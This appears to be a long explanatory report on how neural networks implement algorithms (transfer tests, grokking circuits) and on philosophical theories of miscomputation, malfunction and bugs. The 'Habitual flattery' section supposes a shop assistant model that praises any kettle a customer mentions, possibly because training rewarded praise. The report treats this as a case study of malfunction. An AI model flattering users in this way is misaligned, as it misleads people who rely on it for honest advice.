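On the standard account, in philosophy and in research on the insides of networks, a network implements an algorithm only if its parts match the algorithm's parts. It implements 2(*x* + 1) only if something inside it corresponds to *x* + 1, and it implements 2*x* + 2 only if something inside it corresponds to 2*x*. This is close to what most people mean by a method. Morrison complains that researchers have seldom found such parts. In 2024 he counted only a few circuits, for a few tasks, in a few networks. Perhaps most networks don't have such parts.

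On another account, only inputs and outputs matter, including outputs for new inputs. Testing new inputs can reveal that a network has memorised the four examples, because memorisation alone wouldn't make it turn 5 into 12. But these tests can't distinguish 2*x* + 2 from 2(*x* + 1), however many numbers we try.

Morrison proposes that a network's algorithm depends on how quickly the network learns related tasks. The idea comes from research on learning in people and animals. Someone who plays badminton, for example, usually picks up tennis faster. Suppose we train the network on 4*x* + 2. If it has been using 2*x* + 2, it needs one change, from doubling to multiplying by four, but if it has been using 2(*x* + 1), it needs two, because 4*x* + 2 is 4(*x* + ½). For 4*x* + 4 the reverse is true, because 2(*x* + 1) becomes 4(*x* + 1) with one change, while 2*x* + 2 needs two. A network that has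 memorised four answers has to change all four in either case. Which new task the network learns faster is therefore evidence of its original method.

### A hundred small networks

Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025), tried this on 100 networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each had 101 weights, counting biases. They trained each network on 2*x* + 2 for inputs between −50 and 50, restarting any that failed to learn it. Then they trained each network further on six pairs of new tasks: 4*x* + 2 and 4*x* + 4, 8*x* + 2 and 8*x* + 8, and so on up to 20*x* + 2 and 20*x* + 20. They assigned a method to a network only if, in at least five of the six pairs, the network was faster to learn the task which that method favours.

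By this rule, 13 networks used 2*x* + 2, 54 used 2(*x* + 1), and the other 33 matched neither. If a coin flip had decided each pair, each network would have had about a 22 percent chance of matching one of the two formulas, and the chance of 67 or more matches out of 100 would have been less than one in ten trillion. When the researchers added two more pairs and repeated the sorting with every choice of six pairs from the eight, the results agreed about 85 percent of the time on average.

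The coin-flip calculation rules out noise, but it can't show that the stable difference between the networks comes from their using different algorithms. All the pairs have the same form, so any lasting quirk that makes a network quicker at 4*x* + 4 will probably make it quicker at 8*x* + 8 too.

Other methods didn't recover the same groups. The networks' accuracy, even on inputs as large as 600, didn't show which group they belonged to. The researchers also trained a classifier on 80 networks to predict the group from the weights, and tested it on 20 others. In the best of 100 attempts, it was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always guessing 2(*x* + 1).

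Searching for the intermediate results didn't help either, because simple decoders could read both *x* + 1 and 2*x* perfectly from every hidden layer of the networks. If the input is 3 and a layer contains enough information to give the output 8, a decoder can halve 8 to get *x* + 1 or subtract 2 to get 2*x*. Finding a number in a network therefore doesn't show that the network computed it as a step.

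The team found similar splits in networks that classify images. In one experiment, networks had to sort shapes into two groups, such as squares and circles in one and ellipses and capsules in the other. A network could learn one detector for each group or one for each shape, and a network with a detector for each shape should learn a new grouping faster. Judging by learning speed, 29 of the 60 networks had a detector for each group and 24 had one for each shape. With three-dimensional shapes, the figures were 20 and 36.

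### Can the way a network learns decide what it is doing now?

The hardest case for Morrison's proposal is a tiny network that he and his colleagues built by hand. It multiplies the input by a weight of 2 and adds a second weight of 2, so it plainly doubles and then adds. When they trained it in the ordinary way, it learned 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4, as expected. When they used a training rule that also penalises differences between the two weights, it learned 4*x* + 4 faster, presumably because both weights could rise to 4 together. Judged by learning speed, the same network with the same weights had used 2*x* + 2 under the ordinary rule and 2(*x* + 1) under the other.

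Morrison and colleagues leave open whether this counts against learning speed as a standard or against our usual idea of an algorithm. It is hard to be as certain about the parts of a deployed language model as we are about an I-beam, but parts are still a better standard than learning speed.

Few parts of a language model are as easy to identify as an I-beam in a building. Still, the kettle assistant's weights stay fixed while it answers customers, so its answer doesn't depend on which rule an engineer might use to train it next month. Learning speed is more relevant to predicting what further training will do. It is also hard to measure in the largest language models, which Morrison and colleagues note might need too much fine-tuning data.

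### A network that adds by turning a dial

The best-known case of matching parts comes from modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, nine plus five is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 113 positions, where 100 plus 50 is 37, and then worked out how the models did it.

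Such a clock has 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, few enough for a network to memorise many of them, so researchers hold some back for testing. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a later experiment with the same clock that used about 3,830 pairs for training and the remaining 8,939 for testing. Networks in these experiments often get the training pairs right long before they can do the others, and then improve quite suddenly on the others. Researchers call this grokking.

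The method that Nanda and colleagues found treats each number as an angle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out its steps, with *a* and *b* for the numbers to add and *ω* for a frequency, which fixes how far the dial turns for each unit:

1. Turn *a* into cos(*ωa*) and sin(*ωa*), and do the same for *b*.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle. For the cosine, the rule is cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*ωa*)cos(*ωb*) − sin(*ωa*)sin(*ωb*).
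3. For each possible answer *c*, use another rule of the same kind to compute cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), and add up the results for several frequencies.

The cosine of zero is 1, and no cosine is larger, so the right answer gets the highest score. On the twelve-hour clock, nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The score is 1 for two o'clock, about 0.87 for one and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock, which is directly opposite two.

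With 113 positions, one slow dial barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. Neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. A second dial that turns 40 times as fast puts that neighbour about 127 degrees away, where it scores −0.61. Across both dials, the right answer totals 2 and its neighbour about 0.39. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks.

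The researchers found these waves in the weights and in the numbers that pass through the network. They also removed chosen frequencies to check what the network depended on, a kind of test called ablation. The decoders for *x* + 1 and 2*x* had no such test, so they showed only that those numbers were present in the network. If removing a number ruins the answers, the network was using it.

The same experiments show that a network can have more than one method at a time. Halfway through training, the network is best described as both adding and remembering. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, the formation of the trigonometric circuit, and a final cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the parts of the general method appear before the sudden improvement, but leftovers of the memorised answers interfere with that method. Test results improve sharply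 during the cleanup, as those leftovers disappear.

### How general is the finding?

Training doesn't always produce this method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the transformer's mechanism for passing information between tokens, can use algorithms that don't need the trigonometric rules. The 2025 paper on modular addition reports earlier results in which simpler networks used about half as many frequencies as there are positions on the clock (56 for a clock with 113 positions). It also reports that changes to the training settings led to different circuits. Its title nevertheless claims a universal abstract algorithm. This can be consistent with the earlier results, because different circuits can implement the same algorithm, as different programs can. Whether two circuits share an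 algorithm depends on how much detail we leave out.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends the finding to a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures. The model learned to do clock sums in which the numbers were images. It also combined repeating waves by trigonometric rules, at least in the simple setting where each number had only one picture.

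The other study, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), is about multiplication. Earlier researchers had seen a jumble of all frequencies and concluded that networks multiply by a different and less intelligible method than they use to add. The new study traces the jumble to the wrong mathematical tool. Multiplication on a clock becomes addition if we write each number as a power of the same number. On a clock with seven positions, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (27 is 6 more than three full turns of 7). To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 243, or 5 on the clock. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5. Analysing the network in terms of these exponents revealed a few clear frequencies, and the network turned out to be applying the addition method to the exponents.

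This weakens the argument that networks must have no algorithmic parts if nobody has found any. The multiplication network had such parts, but earlier researchers had looked at them in an unhelpful way. But someone free to choose any mathematical tool may eventually find one that makes almost any network look orderly, so it matters whether removing or altering the supposed parts changes the output as expected.

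### Rules, circuits and bags of heuristics

Clock arithmetic has an exact and compact solution, and the networks that learned it did nothing else. Language is less regular, and studies of larger or less specialised networks have found some general methods but also many ad hoc ones.

Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to follow variables in short programs. If a program sets *a* to 7, then *b* to *a*, then *c* to *b*, the network has to work out that *c* is 7. It first relied on shallow shortcuts and later acquired a mechanism that passes information along the chain, whatever the variable names and values. Researchers confirmed this by altering the network's internal states. But this network, too, was trained for a single formal task.

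For an example in an actual language model, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Kelly, 2026) cites a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early and fairly small model from OpenAI. The circuit helps the model continue a sentence like "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a kettle to" with "Ann". It consists of 26 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in seven groups with different jobs. The number of components involved in choosing one name gives some idea of how much work it would take to explain a whole conversation.

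Even a general circuit may not control the output. Millière and Buckner report evidence that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of subject matter, but that facts stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid conclusion is hard to believe. In such a case, the model contains an algorithm for syllogisms, but that algorithm does not explain the answer.

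A network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello is harder to classify. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal states, and when they changed the state representing one square, the network's next move became legal for the altered board. Later work found what researchers call a "bag of heuristics" rather than the tidy internal model of the game that this result suggested. The heuristics are a large collection of local rules, some of which conflict, that together usually give a good prediction.

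A bag of heuristics can pass Knuth's tests for an algorithm. A network might add 47 and 38 with one rule that favours answers ending in 5 and another that favours answers between 80 and 90. Only 85 satisfies both. Each rule is definite and the procedure ends, and Knuth's tests don't require an algorithm to be short or elegant. But the bag of rules lacks the assurance of a general method. Anyone who understands the trigonometric procedure can see why it works for every pair of numbers on the clock. With a bag of rules, success on 47 plus 38 is little evidence of success on 470 plus 380, because different rules may apply there.

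### The case against looking for algorithms

Some philosophers and scientists think that searching for algorithms in networks is a mistake, or at least unlikely to succeed. Morrison and colleagues connect one version of this view with the philosophers Patricia Churchland, Paul Churchland and William Ramsey. In this version, algorithms are useful fictions, like the old Earth-centred models of the heavens, which predicted where the planets would appear but were wrong about what moved them. Another view is that an algorithm describes the ideal answer to a problem without describing the brain or network that produces it.

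Researchers who take such views often recommend dynamical systems theory, which describes how the state of a whole system changes over time. Morrison and colleagues cite Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) among the works that favour other frameworks. Asking which step of a procedure a network is carrying out may be as misguided as asking the same of a storm.

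The clock networks are a strong counterexample to the claim that algorithms are always fictions, because the steps of their algorithm correspond to parts the networks need. They are much weaker evidence about language models. Researchers could recognise addition by rotation because mathematicians already knew the method, but there is no textbook procedure for writing a friendly reply about a kettle.

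Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel raise a different objection in a 2026 preprint. They argue that we do understand neural networks, since people designed their structure and chose the function they should approximate. They regard networks as statistical models that can give only correlations, and hold that what we don't understand is the data inside them.

The blogger kripken, who works in neuroscience and computer science, replied with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the method it uses, and the physical details that carry out the method. With neural networks, kripken argues, we know the task and the low-level mathematics, but not the methods in between. If you are playing chess against a computer, knowing that it looks only three moves ahead lets you prepare a threat that takes four. Knowing only that it plays chess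 and runs on a certain chip helps little.

Compressing a very large amount of data also takes a method, which answers the point about data. kripken borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang, in which the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. So even if a network has compressed its training data, we still need to ask how it did so.

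kripken also appeals to proofs that large enough networks can, in principle, carry out any algorithm. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) give a general procedure for turning essentially any circuit of logical or arithmetical operations into a neural network. These results refute the claim that networks are incapable of anything except correlation, but they don't tell us what training produces. A large network could also hold an enormous table of remembered answers. kripken accepts this, and says that nobody knows whether training really searches the space of all algorithms.

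A single run of a transformer is also limited because the model has a fixed number of layers and can't loop within the run. A person adding long numbers by hand can repeat the same step for every column, but a transformer can contain only a version of this method that works for numbers up to a certain length. Models that write out intermediate steps get around this limit, because each new run can continue from the text of the last one.

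Kelly agrees that the level of methods is real and that we know little about it. He argues that calling a language model a pattern-matcher is like calling a river gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. Lists of circuits don't satisfy him either, because a complete list of an engine's parts isn't a theory of the engine. He proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression". This is meant to show what a theory would have to explain, and he doesn't claim to have completed one.

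The shop would see the difference between methods when the limit changes. Suppose the system prompt gives the thirty-day limit, and the assistant outputs "thirty". The model may have copied the number from the prompt or produced the number most common in its training data. Both methods give the same answer, as 2*x* + 2 and 2(*x* + 1) do. If the manager then extends the limit in the prompt to forty-five days, a model that copies will output "forty-five", while one that relies on its training data will still output "thirty". This test takes only a minute, but it won't reveal the whole method, since a model might copy from the prompt when asked about kettles and fall back on its training data when asked about mattresses.

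## What makes a computation a malfunction?

If the assistant still outputs "thirty" after the manager has changed the limit, the customer gets a wrong answer, even though every multiplication and addition behind it may be correct. Philosophers of computing have argued for years about whether the computer has malfunctioned in cases like this, mostly using much simpler programs as examples. They disagree about what a malfunction is and about who decides what a machine is supposed to do.

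### Errors of design and errors of operation

In 1950 Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine physically fails to carry out its program, from errors that lie in the program's design. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, developed this into a fuller classification. They describe a computing system at several levels, from the function people want it to have, through its design, algorithm and code, down to the circuits, and ask what can go wrong at each. Manganini (2026), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Milan, lists the four kinds of error in their scheme. Here they are with illustrations from the factorial program:

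| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | People responsible for different levels misunderstand each other | The client wanted the sum of the numbers up to *n*, but the designer specifies the factorial |
| Failure | Someone words a requirement wrongly or turns it into a poor algorithm | The algorithm returns 0 for the input 0, so every answer comes out as 0 |
| Slip | Someone makes an error of syntax or meaning in the code | The programmer types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign |
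| Operational malfunction | The hardware breaks down while the program runs | A bad memory chip turns a stored 6 into a 7 |

"Failure" has an unusual meaning here: it is a flaw in the design, closer to what most engineers call a fault.

Fresco and Primiero classify mistakes, failures, slips and operational malfunctions as miscomputations. They argue that what philosophers usually mean by "malfunction" is only one of these types. Mistakes, failures and slips are design errors attributable to whoever made the system, so only operational malfunctions are attributable to the machine itself.

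### Can a computer miscompute at all?

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini says a system miscomputes if it "fails to follow every step of the procedure it's supposed to follow" until it produces the correct output. He thinks any good theory of computing machines has to explain how this can happen. He also lists five standards by which we might judge a machine: what its designer intended, what the blueprint shows, what the factory built, what the program should have been, and how people should use it.

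Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that breaches of these standards are never, strictly speaking, miscomputations. His case is easier to make for design errors. If a programmer types a plus sign by mistake, the computer adds, as the program requires, so the programmer made the error, not the computer. The same goes for a customer who presses the wrong button.

Broken hardware is harder to dismiss as a case of miscomputation. Dewhurst considers an electronic gate that computes AND by comparing the sum of two voltages with a threshold. If the gate becomes too sensitive, it computes OR instead. (We made the same change to the one-line network by moving *b* from −1.5 to −0.5.) Dewhurst accepts that the gate is a malfunctioning component but denies that it miscomputes, even though it seems obvious that it does. He argues that a gate has no access to its designer's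 intentions, and that for a component to follow a rule is just for it to respond as its physical structure makes it respond. When the structure changes, so does the rule, and the gate follows the new rule perfectly. A machine that has caught fire and stopped computing isn't miscomputing either, because it isn't computing at all.

This argument makes correctness trivial. If the rule is whatever the machine's present structure makes it do, no machine could ever break its rule, and "computes correctly" means the same as "computes". Tucker, another philosopher, distinguishes what a machine is supposed to do from what it actually does, and defines miscomputation as a mismatch between them. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, so he and Tucker disagree mostly about when to use the word. Dewhurst's practical reason for caution is better than his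 theoretical one. People repair a programming error and a broken gate in quite different ways, so using a single name for both can mislead.

The statistician in the kettle example, who objected that nothing had gone wrong inside the model, was in effect agreeing with Dewhurst. The argument supports the statistician about the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that nothing malfunctioned, because a system can compute correctly and still not do what it is for.

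### Doing too little and doing too much

Fresco and Primiero returned to the subject with Luciano Floridi in the paper that the factorial example comes from. The three divide malfunctions into dysfunctions and misfunctions.

A dysfunctional artefact does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect from things of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, because it usually starts the car but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective, because it leaves streaks. But a cheap dart gun that often misses isn't dysfunctional if other cheap dart guns miss as often.

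A misfunctioning artefact may do its job well, but it also does something harmful or unpleasant that nobody intended. The paper's example is a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the user, so Olympus recalled that model.

Floridi and colleagues prefer to say that a camera's function is the good effect we want from it, and that not burning people is a constraint on how it should achieve that effect. Someone might object that burning people is just another dysfunction, because a camera's real function is to take pictures without burning anyone. Floridi and colleagues reply that the function would then also have to include not making smoke, not producing foul smells, not interfering with other appliances, and so on without end.

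The two kinds of malfunction often occur together. If a water heater leaks carbon monoxide, the heater misfunctions, probably because one of its seals dysfunctions. But sometimes no part is broken. One gas oven scorched the floor underneath because the makers had installed no adequate heat shield. It cooked well, and every oven of that model did the same damage. In such a case the type itself misfunctions, which requires three conditions:

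1. Using things of this type typically produces a certain side effect.
2. The side effect gives people a reason not to use them.
3. In principle, there are comparable types with the same function that don't produce it.

### The polluting car and the scorched floor

The third condition distinguishes the oven from cases like a petrol car. The car pollutes the air, which nobody wants, but people don't usually say it is malfunctioning because it produces exhaust fumes.

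Most ovens don't affect the floor, whereas all petrol cars pollute. Floridi and colleagues think this difference points in the right direction, but that the number of cases isn't what matters. They also consider the philosopher Maarten Franssen's definition, on which a thing malfunctions if some feature of it gives us a reason not to use it for its purpose. Pollution is a reason not to drive, so this definition would count every petrol car as malfunctioning. If the reason had to be decisive, a car with a horrible squeal would not count as malfunctioning as long as its owner put up with the noise.

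Their own answer is that a side effect is a misfunction if it is avoidable. We know that cars don't have to squeal and ovens don't have to burn floors, because we have seen others that don't. Burning petrol, however, always pollutes. An alternative counts only if it is available "without extraordinary effort" and about as useful, so an electric car would not have counted when there was nowhere to charge it. The authors expected attitudes to change as cleaner vehicles became common. Oddly, this means that an unchanged car can begin to misfunction because someone else has built a better one.

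### Why no copy of a program is defective

Floridi and colleagues conclude that software can't dysfunction. Suppose a programmer wants a program that multiplies two numbers but mistakenly writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. To call a copy of this program dysfunctional, we would have to show that it does its job worse than other copies, but every copy returns 7. They hold that we should judge each copy against the program it copies, which is one that adds. Each copy adds correctly, so the error is the programmer's.

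They attribute the obvious exceptions to something other than the program. If a scratch on a disc corrupts an instruction, the disc is at fault. If a compiler translates good source code badly, the compiler is at fault, and since the compiler is also software, the fault lies in its design.

A single copy can't misfunction either, for a similar reason. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, which had the same name as a file Windows needed to start. Several thousand computers could no longer start up. No normal copies of the update existed for comparison, so the original account attributes the trouble to the update's design. De Haas and Houkes later argued that this account gives software engineers too much responsibility, because they don't control everything their program runs alongside. They instead blame the engineers of Windows for letting a program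 delete such a file. Manganini points out that this only moves the responsibility to other software engineers.

Floridi and colleagues allow only one kind of software malfunction, in which a whole type misfunctions by comparison with another type. For example, if one word processor restarts whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, and a rival doesn't, the first misfunctions. If there were no rival, they say, we could still compare it with a possible word processor that meets the same requirements, which is why their third condition includes the words "in principle".

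But if we can compare types in this way, it is hard to see why a type can't dysfunction too. The paper mentions that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, we could call that model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, the program that returns 7 is dysfunctional compared with multiplication programs in general. So "software cannot dysfunction" holds only if we compare a program with its own copies. That comparison is reasonable for someone deciding whether to download a fresh copy, which won't help, but it is less useful to someone who needs the program to return 12.

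The point about copies applies well to language models. Every copy of the kettle assistant's weights gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. The one customer in five who gets "sixty" could have got it from any copy, unlike a driver who happens to buy the one car in five with a bad starter motor. The supplier therefore can't help by sending the shop the same weights again.

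### Habitual flattery

This report applies Floridi and colleagues' three conditions to language models, which they didn't discuss. Suppose the shop's assistant habitually flatters people. A customer who lives alone asks whether to buy the three-litre kettle, and the assistant calls it an excellent choice, as it does with any kettle anyone mentions. Does this type of assistant misfunction?

It meets the first condition, since the praise is typical and, we may assume, a side effect. It also meets the second, because someone who wants advice has a reason, though not a decisive one, not to ask an assistant that praises everything.

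People could disagree about the third condition. Suppose another supplier sells a model that answers questions about kettles just as well for the same price, without the praise. Then the flattery is like the scorched floor, and the assistant misfunctions. Now suppose that every way of training out the praise makes the model worse at something the shop needs, perhaps by making it contradict customers who are right. Then no comparable model exists, and the flattery is more like exhaust fumes, an unwelcome effect of a product that is otherwise working normally.

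The verdict is less clear if nobody has built a comparable model that doesn't flatter users, but nobody has shown that it can't be done. The formal definition requires only that a comparable type be possible in principle, so the assistant would misfunction. But the accompanying explanation of avoidability requires an alternative that is available without extraordinary effort, so the assistant would not misfunction until someone found a way to train one without such effort. Two people could therefore agree about everything the assistant has ever output and still disagree about whether it misfunctions. Trying to train the better model might settle the matter, though reading more transcripts wouldn't.

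### What is the assistant for?

The first condition also assumes that the assistant has a function other than flattery, since otherwise flattery would not be a side effect. Philosophers have three main ideas about where an artefact's function comes from.

Most theories of what an artefact is for look to the designer's intention. On the strongest version, we can find out what a microwave oven is for by asking its engineers. More cautious versions also require that at least some artefacts of that kind can do the job, or that the designer has good reason to expect them to do it. Otherwise someone could give a cardboard box the function of travelling through time just by intending it. On these intention-based views, if a language model's developer intended an assistant that gives sound advice, flattery is a side effect.

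Others define function by the history of selection, as biologists do when they explain what a heart is for. On this view, the function of chairs is to provide seating because that is why people have kept making them. This function can differ from what the designer intended. For example, Manganini reports an argument that the true function of high-heeled shoes is to oppress the people who wear them, because that is why the shoes have lasted.

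On this view, flattery by a language model might no longer count as a malfunction. Suppose that during fine-tuning, people gave higher ratings to answers that praised them, and training shifted the weights towards such answers. Training then selected partly for praise, so the assistant is performing its function when it flatters, even if the developer hoped for something else.

The philosopher Hurshman argues that machine-learning systems can only have functions of this selected kind, because their designers don't understand how the systems work and so can't have the well-founded beliefs that the intention view requires. Manganini rightly objects that some machine-learning systems aren't opaque, but large language models are, so the objection doesn't help with them. A better reply is that people can have good reason to rely on something without knowing how it works. For decades before anyone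 understood how aspirin relieves pain, doctors gave it to patients because they had seen that it worked. A developer who has tested an assistant on thousands of questions may also have good reason to rely on it, at least for questions like the ones in the test.

The third idea is that a thing's function depends on how people use it. Manganini reaches a version of this idea through a puzzle about arithmetic.

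### Plus and quus

The puzzle comes from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus" and writes as ⊕:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and otherwise 5

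If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you meant plus. Your past answers don't show it, because they fit both functions. Nor does the fact that you were always disposed to answer 125. People are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, so a disposition shows what you would answer, not what you ought to answer. The sceptic rejects every other candidate he considers, such as mental images, and reaches the paradoxical conclusion that nobody ever means anything by any word.

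Kripke gives two reasons why you can't settle what you mean by "plus" by building a machine that does it, entering 68 and 57, and reading the answer. First, a real machine produces only finitely many outputs before it wears out, so its outputs always fit more than one function. Second, a real machine can break. If it displays 5, it may be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine. He argues that the machine's physical makeup doesn't determine which it is, because that depends on what the designer wanted, and a designer might even want to make use of slipping gears. Manganini adds the example of phones that companies design to wear out early. By this standard, if the company intended a part to fail after three years, the phone is working properly when the part fails.

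This resembles the difficulty with small networks that double and add, but here the two functions give different outputs for some new inputs, such as 68 and 57. The sceptic can then replace 57 with a larger number that nobody has tried, and can do so again after each new test.

Kripke proposes what he calls a sceptical solution, which is to stop looking for a fact inside the speaker. We are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus" when Jones's answers agree with other people's often enough, but this agreement doesn't create a hidden fact that makes the statement true.

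### From words to machines

In the case of the slipping gears, Kripke relied on the designer's intention to say what a machine is for. Manganini argues that Kripke's own puzzle undermines this appeal to intention. According to two leading accounts, by Giuseppe Primiero (her thesis supervisor) and Raymond Turner, the designer's intention sets the standard for a computer through a specification. But a specification consists of symbols, and someone has to mean something by them.

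Manganini's example is a set of traffic lights at a crossroads. The specification requires the North light or the East light to be red at every moment. Engineers can test the lights against this, or use formal methods to check every state the lights could get into, but both methods depend on what "red" means in the specification. If Kripke is right, there is no fact about the specification's author that makes "red" mean red and not some other property, so there is also no fact about which function the lights carry out. Manganini stresses that even someone who knew everything about the machine and its designer couldn't work out which function it was, because there would be no fact to find.

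Her argument is conditional on Kripke's claim that no mental fact fixes meaning. She doesn't defend that claim, and many philosophers reject it. Someone who thinks the designer did mean red can keep the designer's intention as the standard for malfunction.

For those who accept the puzzle, she proposes a solution like Kripke's, using a theory that Primiero developed with Alessandro Buda. On this theory, a computing artefact is correct when different people, including designers, programmers, manufacturers, policymakers and ordinary users, converge in how they use it and want to use it. The specification is then a record of compatible uses, which people revise over time, and is no longer the final standard of correctness.

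Suppose a hardware fault keeps one of the traffic lights red for a few seconds too long, so that both are red at once. The designer had forgotten about pedestrians, and they start using the pause to cross. As more people do this, the designer may eventually add the pause to the specification instead of repairing the fault. If the designer's intention is the standard, the pause was an error until the specification changed. On Manganini's account, the lights were working correctly even before that, because the original specification never ruled out two red lights.

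### Spreadsheet art and a computer virus

*A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) tests the theory on two cases from 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi, who had just retired and didn't want to pay for paints or graphics software, began making pictures with Excel's drawing tools. Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila who couldn't afford an internet connection, wrote a program to steal passwords and emailed it with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". The program affected about a tenth of the computers on the internet.

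Neither man used the software as its designers had foreseen, so a theory based only on the original specification puts both cases in the same category. Buda and colleagues separate them by what happened next. Both uses spread, and experts refined them. Microsoft then improved Excel's drawing tools but began blocking programs like de Guzman's by default. Buda and colleagues define a miscomputation as a system carrying out an unusual use that its specification explicitly forbids, which came to describe the virus but not the pictures.

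This gives a sensible result for the pictures, but a strange one for the virus. According to the paper, no specification at first either included or excluded what de Guzman did. It follows that no miscomputation took place on the day the virus spread, but that the same event would have been one after the rules changed. Most people whose passwords he stole would say something had already gone wrong.

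Users can also agree on something bad. Suppose customers enjoy the assistant's praise, the shop sells more kettles, and the developer has satisfied clients. Their uses converge, so the flattery counts as correct under the theory, and the man with the three-litre kettle has no grounds for complaint about the computation unless he or a policymaker stops accepting it. The theory describes quite well how standards for a product change, but it is less convincing as an account of what those standards ought to be.

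### Three kinds of error in a learned system

Machine learning raises an extra difficulty whichever theory of function we choose. Buda and colleagues divide a learning system into the training data, the program that does the training, and the resulting model. People specify the training program in the ordinary way, but the model's function emerges from training, so in their view the model has no proper functional specification. (Some developers now publish documents that state how a model should behave, but nobody derives the weights from them line by line.) They therefore keep errors of design from the old list and add errors of prediction and errors of justification.

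Design errors lie in the data or the training program. The data may be inconsistent or incomplete, or an engineer may choose two training settings that don't work together. Either flaw affects the resulting model.

Errors of prediction are wrong outputs, such as the label "gibbon" for a picture of a panda that someone has changed too slightly for a person to notice. On this view, some of these errors are inevitable, because a model only approximates the function its developers want, and even a perfect model would lack some of the information it needs. Suppose two customers send the assistant the same message about the same kettle, but one of them bought it in a sale with a shorter limit. Nothing in the message distinguishes them, so any single answer will be wrong for one of them.

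An error of justification is a correct output produced for a bad reason. In one cited experiment, researchers trained a program to tell wolves from dogs using pictures in which the wolves often stood in snow. It did well, but an analysis of its decisions showed that it was relying on the background. The kettle assistant makes the same kind of error if it outputs the right limit only because that number is common in its training data. When the manager changes the limit, the same output is wrong, which makes it an error of prediction.

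The avoidability test helps sort prediction errors, although Buda and colleagues don't apply it. An error that comes from missing information can't be a misfunction, because no comparable model would do better. Many other errors are harder to judge. Buda and colleagues mention that several models trained on the same data can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular cases. So for a given wrong answer, there may well be an equally accurate model that gets it right but gets something else wrong. That wrong answer was then avoidable, even if the overall error rate perhaps wasn't. It is disputed whether most false statements by language models are avoidable.

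Buda and colleagues add two more categories of miscomputation, based on what people want from a system. An implementation miscomputation is a bad approximation of what the designer intended, and an instruction miscomputation is output that conflicts with what the user asked for. Manganini's thesis illustrates both with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which she and her co-authors tried 64 times between August 2024 and May 2025. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, they got realistic photographs of varied people. When they asked for a person holding a knife, they got cartoons of male characters, including a tomato, holding wooden spoons. When they added "in the kitchen" to the knife prompt, they got photographs of people holding knives.

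They suspect an automatic safeguard against violent or racially biased pictures, which the mention of a kitchen made unnecessary. They couldn't inspect the system, but the guess is plausible. If it is right, the wooden spoon was an instruction miscomputation for anyone who needed a picture of a knife, but a success for a designer who wanted to keep weapons out of the pictures. The tomato was probably a failure even for that designer.

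## Can a model have a bug when nobody specified its behaviour in full?

Before ordinary software runs, engineers try to settle what counts as wrong by writing a specification. This works well for a function that returns the date after a given date. Engineers can specify the calendar, the allowed ranges for months and days, and what should happen if someone enters 31 June. If the function returns 30 February for even one input, it has a bug, even if it is right for every other date.

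In the Carnegie Mellon textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) compares this function with one that transcribes speech. The description of the second function can be a single line asking for the text spoken in the audio file, but that line doesn't settle what the output should be for a mumbled word or a cough. People use machine learning for such tasks because they can't write down rules for a programmer to implement. So a learned model seems to have no definite specification that its behaviour could violate.

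Specifications for ordinary programs are often sketchy too. According to *Introduction to Software Development Tooling*, a set of course notes, a specification can be "just a vague notion in your mind" of what the program should do, and a program that deviates from it has a bug. Developers also disagree about which problems are bugs. In *It's not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects by hand and found about a third in the wrong category. Some reports filed as bugs had led to a new feature or a documentation change rather than a code fix. On average, 39 percent of the files marked as defective had never had a bug.

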